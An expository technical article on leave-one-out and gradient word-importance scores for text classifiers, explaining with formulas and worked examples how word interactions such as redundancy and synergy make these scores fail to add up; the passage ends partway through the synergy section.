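# Word interactions and the limits of leave-one-out and gradient importance scores

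## How words are scored by removal and by gradients

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model. On text, they give each word an importance score, and software usually shows the scores as a heatmap, with stronger color behind words that score higher. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a software library of the same name on the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!". A version of the language model BERT that sorts text into six emotions labels the sentence "joy", and most of the heatmap's color falls on "thrilled".

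People read a heatmap like this to find out which words the prediction depended on. For example, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares two requests for legal advice. In one, the model's answer depends mostly on the alleged crime. In the other, it depends on the person's name, which should make no difference, and an auditor would want to investigate that. A heatmap describes the model rather than the text, so it can put heavy color on a word that a human reader would ignore.

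### Tokens, outputs and the value function

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token in later calculations. A model that classifies text outputs a probability for each possible answer. The answer with the highest probability is its prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

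Confidence is easy to understand but awkward to do arithmetic with, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Log-odds avoid this. They are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers: a review that is positive with probability 0.9 and negative with probability 0.1 has log-odds of ln 9, about 2.2, and at 0.99 against 0.01 the log-odds are about 4.6. Poché and colleagues made a related choice in their library, which by default scores words against logits, the raw numbers that a classifier computes before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion ties the answers together, so that evidence for one lowers all the others. (The difference between two logits is exactly the log-odds between those two answers.)

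All removal-based methods can share one notation. Let N be the set of all words in the input and S any subset of N. The value function f(S) is the model's output when the input keeps only the words in S, so f(N) is the output on the full text. For a model that generates text, f is often the log-probability of the response it gave. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into this scheme. They differ in how they remove words, which output they track, and how they turn the values of f into scores.

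### The leave-one-out score

The leave-one-out score of word i is the fall in the model's output when that word goes and all the others stay:

score(i) = f(N) − f(N without i)

If a model is 88% confident in its answer and 62% confident after "funny" is removed, "funny" scores 0.26. A negative score means that the model is more confident without the word. A score near zero means only that the output hardly changes when the word is removed and every other word stays.

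The method came into language processing in 2016. Early that year Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, computed an "omission score" by deleting a word and measuring how far the network's internal representation of the sentence moved. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the effect on the network's decision, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Later papers generally credit them with leave-one-out. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives the version now in common use, which is the plain difference in the probability of the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct.

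Li and colleagues tested their score on three recurrent networks that rate sentences from film reviews. Averaged over all test sentences containing the word, "greatest" scored 9.5 in the most accurate network and 0.7 in the least accurate one, so the better model relied much more on obvious sentiment words. They also used negative scores to find mistakes. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which carries a negative label, "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning the network did better without it, apparently because it could not handle the concession. The paper, which introduced the method, also looked beyond single words by searching for the smallest set of words whose joint removal flips the decision.

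### Ways to take a word out

The formula does not specify how to remove word i. Researchers do this in several ways, and the choice affects the score.

Deleting a word moves every later word up one place. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) shows how this changes attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. In its example, the weight from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting the "is" between them makes the two words adjacent and raises the weight to 0.12, while replacing "is" with a placeholder for unknown words raises it only to 0.08. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect on grammar tests. Language models did worse when the researchers deleted function words (such as "the" and "of") than when they blocked attention to and from those words but kept their positions. A deletion score therefore combines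 the effect of removing the word with the effect of removing its position.

Masking replaces the word with a special token. This token is a familiar input for BERT, which was trained throughout to guess the words hidden behind it. But *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* argues that a model trained this way may partly restore the removed word, which would lower the word's score. Masking is still a standard choice. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses it for current language models, substituting the mask at the embedding level.

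A researcher can also keep the word's position in the input and set its embedding to zero. This is simple and works on any network. However, a zero vector is not the embedding of any word, and the model may not treat it as "no information".

To test how much the removal method matters, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the text. Because the missing tokens were the same each time, any difference in accuracy had to come from the removal method. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked all attention to them. On a film-review task, zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more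 than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. The researchers interpreted the extra loss as a sign of how unnatural the altered text is to the model.

Their fifth way, marginalizing, averages the model's output over words that could plausibly fill the slot. It often came out more than 10 points behind the best. Yet *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) had found it better than zeroing at picking out the important tokens, because the model's confidence fell faster when tokens were removed in the order of its scores. These results conflict less directly than they seem to, because a steep fall counts against a removal method when the tokens are random but in favor of a scoring method when the tokens are supposed to be the important ones. Marginalizing is still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For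 Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability when that one token could be anything in the vocabulary, then taking the log.

### The gradient score

Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model, or forward pass, for every word. This takes little computation for a tweet, but a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 10,000 extra passes. The gradient score estimates the same quantity with less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding measures how fast the output would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all words at once. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding and its gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

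Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, explain why this should approximate removal. Near the actual input, a straight line approximates the output as a function of one word (a first-order Taylor expansion), and following the line down to the point where the word is absent gives the predicted fall. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an exact relation that makes the error visible. Applied to a word with embedding $v_i$, it reads:

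$$f(N) - f(N \text{ with } v_i \text{ set to zero}) = \int_0^1 v_i \cdot \nabla_{v_i} f(\alpha v_i)\, d\alpha$$

On the right, α scales the word's embedding from zero to its full size while all other words stay fixed, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. The gradient score uses only the gradient at the end, where α = 1. The two scores agree if the gradient is constant along this path. If the output levels off before α reaches 1, the final gradient is small and the gradient score misses most of the word's effect. The formula also shows that the gradient score estimates the effect of zeroing a word's embedding, which differs from the effect of deleting the word.

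The gradient estimate can be good in practice. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, and they report that choosing words by gradient gave the same results as trying every removal.

| | Leave-one-out | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for n words | n extra forward passes | one forward and one backward pass |
| Access needed | outputs only | the model's internals |
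| Result | exact effect of one chosen removal | estimate of the effect of zeroing |

Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, so it isn't possible for many commercial models, which customers can reach only through an online interface. Rauba and colleagues instead swap each token for others with similar embeddings and compare the model's answers. They compare batches of answers because a chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next even when the prompt stays the same.

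### A model that adds up

Both scores are exactly right for one kind of model, the additive model, whose output is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each word present. The standard example is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. Suppose such a classifier scores film reviews by log-odds (positive against negative), with a constant of 0.2 and weights of +1.5 for "funny", +1.0 for "warm", +0.1 for "film", −0.8 for "slow" and zero for every other word. For "a warm, funny but slow film" the log-odds are 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.0, which gives a 0.88 probability that the review is positive.

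Without "funny", the log-odds drop to 0.5, so its leave-one-out score is 1.5, which equals its weight. Every other word's leave-one-out score also equals its weight. For the gradient score, suppose the classifier computes each word's weight as the dot product of its embedding with a fixed vector, say (1, −1), and the embedding of "funny" is (1.8, 0.3). The gradient of the log-odds with respect to any word's embedding is then (1, −1), regardless of the other words, so the gradient score of "funny" is also 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

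| Word | Weight | Both scores, log-odds | Leave-one-out, probability | Gradient, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| warm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| slow | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The last two columns show why the scale matters. Measured in probability, neither score recovers the weights and the two no longer agree, even for a model this simple. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens near 1, so removing "slow" can raise the probability only slightly.

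Real networks sometimes come close to this ideal. Ancona and colleagues proved that leave-one-out and several gradient methods coincide on linear models, and when they trained a very shallow network on film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent scores. They concluded that each word contributed to the network's output almost independently of the context. Such a classifier cannot handle "not good", where "good" alone makes the output more positive but the pair makes it more negative. An interaction is the part of a group of words' joint effect that the words' separate effects do not account for.

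### Other single scores, and current use

Two other methods also give each word a single score. LIME, which produced the heatmap for "thrilled", runs the model on many copies of the input with random words missing and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's score is its weight in that linear model.

The Shapley value of a word is the average change in output when the word is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the words could be added. The idea comes from game theory, and the SHAP software made it popular. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) points out that an exact calculation needs f(S) for every possible selection of words. A 20-word sentence has more than a million selections, so software estimates the value from samples.

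Methods that give each word a single score are still used with larger models. The library of Poché and colleagues offers ten attribution methods, four that alter the input and six that use gradients, and all return one score per element. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares SHAP, LIME, masking one token at a time and a gradient score on medical abstracts. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, apply leave-one-out to reports of workplace accidents to see which words led a classifier to a given injury code. They describe this use as purely exploratory, which seems about right for a single heatmap. New gradient scores for language models also keep appearing, as in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026).

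Much recent work uses the same formula but removes passages, documents or steps instead of words. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes one component at a time from the record of an AI agent's actions and measures how much less likely the behavior under study becomes. *Jevidence* (2026) uses leave-one-out over parts of a document as a baseline, which takes m + 1 passes for m parts. It also trains its own method, which needs less compute, to predict leave-one-out scores.

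Some of these uses rely on the scores more than a heatmap does. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that each passage gets a share of the credit. It treats a passage with less than an equal share as something the model already knew from training. Dividing credit this way makes sense if the scores are parts of a whole, as they are for the bag-of-words classifier.

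Researchers are also still trying to reduce the computation that leave-one-out scoring requires. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates all n leave-one-out scores at once. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, and the guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that the higher-order terms in its response to removals shrink fast enough. In their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the terms shrank in a way consistent with that assumption.

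## What leave-one-out and gradient scores assume about adding up

A leave-one-out score gives the exact effect of removing one word, however the model combines words. But adding up the scores of several words, converting them into shares of the credit, or using them to predict the effect of removing several words at once works only if each word contributes separately.

Ancona and colleagues turned this into a measurable property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every group of n words, the scores add up to the fall in output when the whole group is removed. Leave-one-out has Sensitivity-1 by construction, but it can have Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is additive. If the scores add up correctly for every group, then the output for any set S of kept words is f(N), the output for the full input, minus the scores of the missing words. This equals a constant plus a fixed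 amount for each word present, which means the model is additive.

They also measured how quickly the summed scores become inaccurate as more features are removed. On image and film-review classifiers, they removed a hundred random groups of features of each size and correlated the summed scores with the actual fall in output. For leave-one-out, the correlation fell as the groups grew, although it stayed near its maximum for the very shallow film-review network that behaved almost additively. The test is fairly lenient, since sums that were always double the actual fall would still correlate perfectly with it.

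### The output as a sum over groups of words

To see exactly what goes wrong, it helps to split the output into one term for each group of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

Here T runs over all groups of words within S, including single words and the empty group. The term m(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the words in T are present together. The terms can be worked out from the smallest groups upward:

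- m(∅) = f(∅)
- m({i}) = f({i}) − f(∅)
- m({i, j}) = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅)

Each new term is whatever remains of f(T) after subtracting the terms of all smaller groups inside T. So the expansion always exists, and there is only one. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, a paper on the memory stores of AI agents, states this for any function that assigns a number to every set. Mathematicians call it the Möbius expansion, and game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) gives the general formula, in which |T| is the number of words in T:

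$$m(T) = \sum_{U \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|U|} f(U)$$

*Aumann-SHAP* applies it to the difference between two complete inputs, where a feature outside the set takes its value from the other input instead of being removed, so the same algebra covers replacing words as well as removing them. A model is additive exactly when m(T) is zero for every group of two or more words.

The leave-one-out score follows by subtraction. The output f(N) is the sum of all the terms, and f(N without i) is the sum of the terms for groups that do not contain i. What remains is every term that involves word i:

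$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)$$

An interaction among three words therefore enters three scores, each time in full. Adding up all the scores counts each term once per member:

$$\sum_{i} \text{score}(i) = \sum_{T} |T|\, m(T)$$

The quantity to be explained, f(N) − f(∅), counts each of these terms only once.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove the result for leave-one-out and derive similar formulas for thirteen other methods. They give the example of a model that recognizes a study from the objects in the room. A book adds 3 to the output, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2, so the output is 5 when all three are present. The leave-one-out scores are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp, which add up to 9. The Shapley value instead divides each interaction equally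 among its members, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each, which add up to 5.

Deng and colleagues propose, as one principle of a fair method, that the shares of an interaction should add up to the interaction. Leave-one-out violates this principle, which matters for anyone who divides the scores by their sum to get percentages, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* does with passages. In the study example, the book would get 56% of the credit by leave-one-out and 73% by Shapley value. Negative interactions instead lower the total, so the scores can add up to much less than the output they are supposed to explain.

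Shapley values add up to the right total for the full text, but they don't solve the problem of interactions. Each word still gets one number, and these numbers don't necessarily predict the effect of removing any smaller group of words. In the study example, removing the desk lowers the output by 2, not by ⅔.

### Removing two words

The second difference measures the interaction of words i and j in the full text:

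D(i, j) = f(N) − f(N without i) − f(N without j) + f(N without i and j)

A negative value means redundancy, where either word can substitute for the other, and a positive value means synergy, where the two words have a larger effect together than their separate effects combined.

In the expansion, D(i, j) is the sum of m(T) over every group that contains both i and j, so it can differ a lot from the single term m({i, j}). Without a book, the desk and the lamp add nothing to the output, so their pair term is zero. With the book, their second difference is 2. The second difference is probably more useful for explaining a prediction, because it needs only the full text and three nearly complete versions of it, whereas m({i, j}) depends on how the model handles fragments of one or two words.

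Two identities follow from the definition. The scores of i and j add up to 2f(N) − f(N without i) − f(N without j). Subtracting the second difference leaves f(N) − f(N without i and j), so:

**fall in output when both words go = score(i) + score(j) − D(i, j)**

For the other identity, compare the score of j before and after i goes. Before, it is f(N) − f(N without j). Afterwards, it is f(N without i) − f(N without i and j). The change between them is exactly −D(i, j):

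**score of j once i is gone = score(j) − D(i, j)**

When one word of a pair is removed, redundancy raises the score of the remaining word and synergy lowers it. A word with a score near zero can become the most important word in the text once the other is removed, even if the original scores were correct. Removing word i changes the score of word j by exactly as much as removing j changes the score of i.

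For three words, the fall in output is the sum of the three scores, minus the three second differences, plus a third difference (the sum of m(T) over every group that contains all three). Larger groups follow the same alternating pattern. Ten words have ten scores but 45 second differences, so pair interactions that hardly matter for two words can add up to a large error for ten. This is probably one reason Ancona and colleagues found lower correlations for larger groups.

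Leave-one-out scores cannot show whether a model is additive. They come from n + 1 outputs: one for the full text and one for each missing word. An additive model with the scores as its weights can always reproduce these outputs exactly. If a model's output changed by some fixed amount for every pair of missing words, its leave-one-out scores would stay the same, because no leave-one-out input lacks two words.

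Behnam proves a general version of this. To determine all the terms for groups of up to d members, the data must include sets of at least d + 1 different sizes. Leave-one-out supplies two sizes, n and n − 1, which is enough for an additive model but not for one with pair terms. A standard regression still returns a number for each item when the data do not determine it, so the user cannot tell from the result that anything is wrong. Checking one pair of words takes one more run of the model, with both words missing, so checking every pair in a 20-word sentence takes 190 more runs.

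### What the gradient score adds

The gradient score also relies on the straight-line approximation, which is separate from the question of whether words interact.

Let $d_i$ be the embedding of word i minus the embedding that replaces it, so that subtracting $d_i$ removes the word. If the researcher sets the embedding to zero, $d_i$ is the embedding itself. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of word i, and let $H_{ij}$ be the table of second derivatives with respect to the embeddings of i and j. The tables for all pairs together form the Hessian matrix. With all derivatives taken at the full text, the second-order Taylor expansion for removing both words is:

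$$f(N \text{ without } i \text{ and } j) \approx f(N) - g_i \cdot d_i - g_j \cdot d_j + \tfrac{1}{2} d_i^\top H_{ii} d_i + \tfrac{1}{2} d_j^\top H_{jj} d_j + d_i^\top H_{ij} d_j$$

Leaving out every term with j gives the expansion for removing i alone, and therefore the leave-one-out score:

$$\text{score}(i) \approx g_i \cdot d_i - \tfrac{1}{2} d_i^\top H_{ii} d_i$$

Inserting the expansions into the second difference cancels everything except the last term:

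$$D(i, j) \approx d_i^\top H_{ij} d_j$$

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) splits the Hessian in the same way, into a part for each feature's own curvature and a part for interactions. Its features are single numbers, so the first part is the diagonal of the matrix. A word's embedding has hundreds of numbers, so the word's own part is the whole block $H_{ii}$.

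The gradient score keeps only $g_i \cdot d_i$. It drops the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2} d_i^\top H_{ii} d_i$ and all higher-order terms for the same word. The term with $H_{ij}$ appears in neither score, so even a perfectly accurate gradient estimate for each word would not predict the effect of removing two words together.

Gradient scores can reflect interactions between words, because the gradient at the full text depends on which other words are present. Deng and colleagues (2023) describe gradient times input as passing on only a first-order effect of the word itself, which is true in the sense of an expansion around the full text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example f = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Each gradient score and each leave-one-out score is 1, so both methods assign a total of 2 to an output of 1, counting the interaction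 twice.

The product shows that a gradient score can match leave-one-out perfectly while the scores fail to add up. The opposite also happens, when each word contributes separately but along a curve:

| Output | Do leave-one-out scores add up? | Does the gradient score match leave-one-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ | yes | yes |
| Sum of two separate curves, one for x₁ and one for x₂ | yes | no |
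| Product x₁x₂ | no | yes |
| Probability computed from a weighted sum | no | no |

Gradient and leave-one-out scores can disagree completely where the output has leveled off. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the gradient score is zero although removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth case, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Removing the input lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient score is 0.034, and adding the curvature term raises the estimate only to 0.12. A Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes to the input, and removing a whole word is a large change.

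The estimate of the second difference has the same weakness. For a smooth model, the exact value is the average of $d_i^\top H_{ij} d_j$ over all combinations of partly removed i and partly removed j, and the value at the full text can be far from this average. Integrated Hessians, a method for scoring pairs, also averages second derivatives along a path. For example, in a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero, the logits consist of linear pieces joined at edges, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Taylor formula then gives an interaction of zero, even though removing a word can move the input onto a different piece, where the other words have different effects.

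How much the curvature matters depends on the model and its confidence. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, studied ReLU networks that sort images into many classes, taking the loss (the negative log-probability of the label) as the output. They proved that when the network is confident, the Hessian has approximately rank one and points in the same direction as the gradient, so including it hardly changes the heatmap. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the heatmaps with and without the Hessian were similar at high confidence and could differ greatly at low confidence.

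This is reassuring for gradient heatmaps of confident image classifiers, but I would not assume it holds for language models without a test. Attention multiplies numbers that come from different words, which adds another source of curvature.

When the Hessian is rank-one along the gradient, each second difference is approximately the product of the two words' gradient scores times a common factor, so the interactions need not be zero. An additive model would show the same pattern if its output were measured on a curved scale such as probability.

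### A ranking test that does not depend on the scale

Second differences depend on the scale of the output. In the bag-of-words classifier for "a warm, funny but slow film", the second difference of "warm" and "funny" is zero in log-odds but −0.095 in probability. Removing "funny" raises the probability score of "warm" from 0.150 to 0.245, even though the model only adds up weights. An interaction measured in probability could therefore come from the scale alone. Looking at the order of the scores offers a way around this.

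Suppose the output is an increasing function h of a sum of fixed word weights:

$$f(S) = h\Big(b + \sum_{k \in S} w_k\Big)$$

If a model's output is an increasing function h of a sum of word weights w_i, removing words never reorders the leave-one-out scores of the words that remain. Take any set S that still contains words i and j, and let z be the sum for S. The score of i is h(z) − h(z − w_i), and the score of j is h(z) − h(z − w_j). Because h is increasing, i has the higher score exactly when w_i is greater than w_j. This condition does not depend on which other words are in S, so the order never changes.

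One can therefore test additivity by computing the scores, removing a word, and computing the scores of the remaining words again, which takes 2n runs for a text of n words. If two of the remaining words have changed places in the ranking, no additive model can reproduce the outputs, whether they are expressed as probabilities, log-odds or any other increasing function of probability. By the second removal identity, words i and j (with i ranked higher) change places after the removal of k exactly when D(i, k) − D(j, k) exceeds the gap between their scores.

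The same test works for gradient scores. If h is smooth with a positive slope, each word's gradient score is the slope of h times a number that depends only on that word. Removing other words changes only the slope, which is the same for all the words.

A change in order is strong evidence, but an unchanged order proves little, because interactions may be too small to close the gaps between the scores. The test also cannot detect some departures from a plain sum. If a model averages the word weights, it divides by the same number whichever word is removed, so the order still follows the weights.

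The proof has two main limits. First, it requires the output to depend on a single sum, which is not the case for a classifier with three or more classes. Suppose a model chooses among joy, anger and sadness, and each class has its own sum of word weights. One word counts only against anger and another only against sadness. While anger is the main alternative to joy, the word against anger matters more to the probability of joy. Removing a third word can make sadness the main alternative, which reverses the ranking of the first two words even though all three sums are additive. A researcher can avoid this by tracking the log-odds between two chosen classes, which are a single sum. Second, even with two classes, the researcher must keep tracking the same class after the prediction flips, because switching to the other class reverses the order of the scores.

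The weights must also stay fixed. In some additive models a word's weight depends on its position, so deleting an early word changes the weights of all the later ones. The ranking of the scores can then change even though the words don't interact. Masking avoids this problem because every word keeps its position. The mask token may have its own weight, but this only shifts each word's effective weight by a fixed amount.

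### What researchers call the assumption

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state the assumption most explicitly, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They reviewed how researchers judge faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and found three assumptions behind the tests. One, the "linearity assumption", holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that "the contributions of different parts of the input are independent from each other". They do not necessarily endorse this assumption, and they note that critics have had good reason to question it.

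The linearity assumption has two parts, that some words can matter more than others and that each word contributes independently. Only the second requires the model to be additive.

Jacovi and Goldberg connect the assumption that word scores add up to heatmaps and erasure tests. In an erasure test, a researcher removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and expects the prediction to change, or removes the lowest-ranked words and expects it to stay the same. Both versions remove several words at once. If two words are redundant, each can correctly score near zero, but removing both can still flip the prediction. The explanation then fails the test even though every score is exact.

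They also argue that looking for counterexamples is unproductive, because any explanation that simplifies a model will be wrong somewhere. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For additivity, this means measuring how large the second differences are compared with the scores. These differences may well be small enough to ignore for a sentiment classifier on short, plain reviews.

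Other researchers describe the same assumption in different terms:

- Feng and colleagues write that a heatmap suggests a weighted combination of words, as in a linear model. They make an exception for models that really do take a weighted sum, and their example is a network that averages word embeddings. (Even there, nonlinear layers after the averaging can make the words interact.)
- Singla and colleagues list two assumptions behind existing heatmaps. One is that the loss is almost linear near the input, and the other is that each feature's importance can be judged in isolation, with all other features fixed.
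- Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, speak of an "implicit linear model": if a word has a certain score, removing it should lower the output by that amount. Their definition of an additive model allows a word's weight to depend on its position.

The survey by Sarpong and Commey classifies methods by their mathematical assumptions. It covers 105 works and writes the explanation in a common form:

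$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\phi_i$ is the word's score. The function g is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the complex one. According to the survey, LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods share this form and differ only in how they compute the scores. Gradient times input gives scores with the correct total only if the model is linear.

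Sarpong and Commey describe leave-one-out as an estimate of the Shapley value that measures each word's contribution only when all the other words are present. They say the estimate is unbiased when the removed features are independent of the rest, but statistical independence is not enough. In their own example x₁x₂, leave-one-out gives each input 1 and the Shapley value gives each ½, regardless of how the inputs are distributed in the data. The two methods are certain to agree only if the inputs do not interact.

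## Three ways words interact, with worked examples

Two words in a text can duplicate each other, they can affect the model's output only when both are present, or one can reverse the other's effect. Four outputs are enough to show each pattern: the output with neither word, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The leave-one-out scores and the terms m(T) can be calculated from these outputs by subtraction.

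The gradient score requires one more assumption, because it depends on how the output changes while a word is only partly present. Let x₁ and x₂ scale the embeddings of the two words from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The simplest function through all four outputs is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = m(\emptyset) + m(\{1\})\,x_1 + m(\{2\})\,x_2 + m(\{1,2\})\,x_1 x_2$$

This function is linear in each word separately, so its gradient scores equal its leave-one-out scores. A real network can produce the same four outputs but vary nonlinearly between them, so its gradient scores can differ from its leave-one-out scores.

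### Redundancy

Suppose a model detects praise in film reviews, and either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough by itself:

| Words kept, S | f(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" | 1 | 1 |
| "brilliant" | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | −1 |

| Word | Leave-one-out, both present | Leave-one-out, other word gone | Gradient, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| brilliant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

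With both words in the text, each scores zero, although together they account for the whole output. On a heatmap, they would look like words that have no effect on the output. The second difference is −1, so deleting "superb" raises the score of "brilliant" from 0 to 1.

The gradient gives the same zeros. Here f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and its slope in x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is zero when the second word is fully present. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same behavior, which they call saturation, in a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. With both inputs at 1, neither changing one input slightly nor removing it completely affects the output.

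In *Explaining Explanations*, which introduced Integrated Hessians, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) found saturation in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they had trained to judge sentiment. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives all interacted positively. The sign is opposite to the table's because these negative words lower the output. If the outputs are 0, −1, −1 and −1, the second difference is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. A negative interaction therefore means redundancy only when the words raise the output, as they usually do when a researcher tracks the model's own prediction and looks at the words that support it.

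In ordinary text, nobody knows for certain which words a model treats as interchangeable. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, therefore planted code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt" in routine clinical notes and instructed six models to classify a note as needing immediate care if it contained one. These were language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. When a note contained one code word, every scoring method found it almost every time. When it contained two, either of which was enough for the classification, only 64% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest were code words, compared with at least 97% for Shapley values. Leave-one-out probably did this well only because removing one code word still lowered the probability slightly.

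### Three interchangeable words

Now add "wonderful", which would also be enough by itself:

| Words kept, S | f(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 1 | 1 |
| any two | 1 | −1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Every leave-one-out score is still zero, and so is every second difference (1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0). A researcher who checked all the single words and pairs would find no sign that these words matter. Only the third difference is nonzero (1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1).

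More generally, a test that removes up to k words at a time misses k + 1 interchangeable words. The number of runs grows quickly with k. In a 20-word sentence, checking every group of three takes 1,140 runs on top of the 190 for pairs, and still misses four interchangeable words.

Delaunay's results show the same drop from two words to three. An estimator that extends leave-one-out to pairs recovered the "either word" rule in 79% of evaluations with two code words, but in only 20% with three. Switching from probability to log-odds raised the two-word figure to 94%, while the three-word figure remained low at about 18%.

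The terms m({i, j}) do reveal the redundancy: they are −1 in the table because they compare the two words with no third copy present. Delaunay computed this term for known pairs of code words by running the model four times, with neither word, each word alone, and both. The sign was correct in 98 to 100% of cases. But the researcher must first know which two words to test, and single-word leave-one-out scores cannot identify them when the scores are all zero.

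The same problem arises when the contributors are AI agents instead of words. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) give the example of three agents that all submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3. When Jiang, Zhu and Zhu added a clone of every agent to a system that answers medical questions, the leave-one-out ranking had zero correlation with the Shapley ranking.

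### Synergy

Suppose a model detects whether a text is about food. Neither "hot" nor "dog" tells it anything alone, but "hot dog" does:

| Words kept, S | f(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "hot" | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

| Word | Leave-one-out, both present | Leave-one-out, other word gone | Gradient, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

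Each leave-one-out score is correct, but together the two scores count the interaction twice. If a model needs all ten words of a phrase, the sum of their scores is ten times too large. The second difference for "hot dog" is +1, so removing "hot" lowers the score of "dog" from 1 to 0.

The gradient scores in the table come from f = x₁x₂. A network could instead compute the smaller of its two inputs, which also gives 1 only when both words are present. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the gradient of this function assigns all the importance to the smaller input. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.9. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.9, but the gradient scores are 0 and 0.9, because a slight change to the larger input has no effect. A gradient heatmap could leave "hot" blank even though the output depends on it. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while all inputs grow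 together from zero, has the same problem here.

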